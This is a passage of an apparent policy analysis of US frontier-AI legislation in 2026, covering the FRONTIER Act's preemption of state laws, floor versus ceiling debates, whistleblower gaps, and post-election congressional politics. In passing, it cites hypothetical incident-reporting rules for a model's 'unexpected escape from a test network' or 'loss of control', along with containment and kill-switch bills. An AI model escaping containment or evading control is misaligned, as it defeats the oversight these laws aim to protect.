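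Timing makes this dependence worse. The bill's ban on state duties would apply as soon as the bill became law. If that happened on 1 March 2027, the first federal rules would not be due until the end of August, and companies would not have to publish frameworks until March 2028. In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill but asks Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready. The bill bars only "new" obligations and does not say whether those include obligations under laws already in force, so a court might have to decide.

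Trahan's November revision would turn the maximum into a minimum, or "floor". Federal law would displace weaker state laws but not stronger ones. The choice of regulator would then matter less, because New York or California could make up for a timid federal office. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that somebody would have to judge which state laws are more protective. Suppose a state gave developers 15 days to report any unexpected escape from a test network, while federal law gave them 72 hours but covered only a "loss of control". The state's law would cover more incidents but allow more time to report them. If the Commerce Department made the judgement, a Secretary who disliked state regulation could use it to strike down good laws, so a court would be a safer choice.

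The floor also removes much of the industry's reason to accept a federal regulator. Companies have supported national rules partly to avoid a different set in each state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a few safety rules for a handful of frontier developers. Companies do want a single rulebook, though, and a bill that doesn't provide one will have less industry support.

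In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the July bill's preemption and also to its lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. Members of the public could report safety incidents, but an employee who knew that a company had misled its verifier would have no dedicated channel. The June draft had at least prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, which had not reached a committee vote by late November.

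### The new majorities

Supporters tried to move the FRONTIER Act before the November elections. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of early September, LegiScan listed no action on the bill after its referral to two committees (*US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders on 16 September. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill.

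Democrats then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. AI helped to decide the election. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though the question combined AI safety with local opposition to data centres. Because Democrats will write the bills, a federal minimum is now more likely than a federal maximum. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, has said he would reject a federal maximum and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He also wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends.

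The majorities are too small to pass a law on their own. Under the Senate's current rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. His administration has asked Congress for a single national standard, and in February it told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier bill, although Fiefia is a Republican. The administration would probably dislike a law that left stricter state rules in place.

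Obernolte's position therefore still matters. Lau and colleagues report that he had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him. Besides the floor, she wants to expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These changes would strengthen the regulator, but each could lose a Republican vote. One possible compromise is a federal maximum that would begin only after the Commerce Department had issued adequate rules and would end if the department stopped enforcing them.

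Other cross-party groups are forming. Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has leaders from both parties and plans to help write bills.

Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle the legislation, which could affect which department gets the powers. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees, the AI Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security, and the American AI Security Act to Energy and Commerce and Intelligence. A committee has a reason to favour a department it already oversees, because it would then keep its influence over the new regulator. A select committee on AI could compare the plans without that bias. But the House often limits select committees to investigating and recommending,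 and in that case the existing committees would still write the law.

In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined to rule out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee with the House. Schumer has not said whether he wants one.
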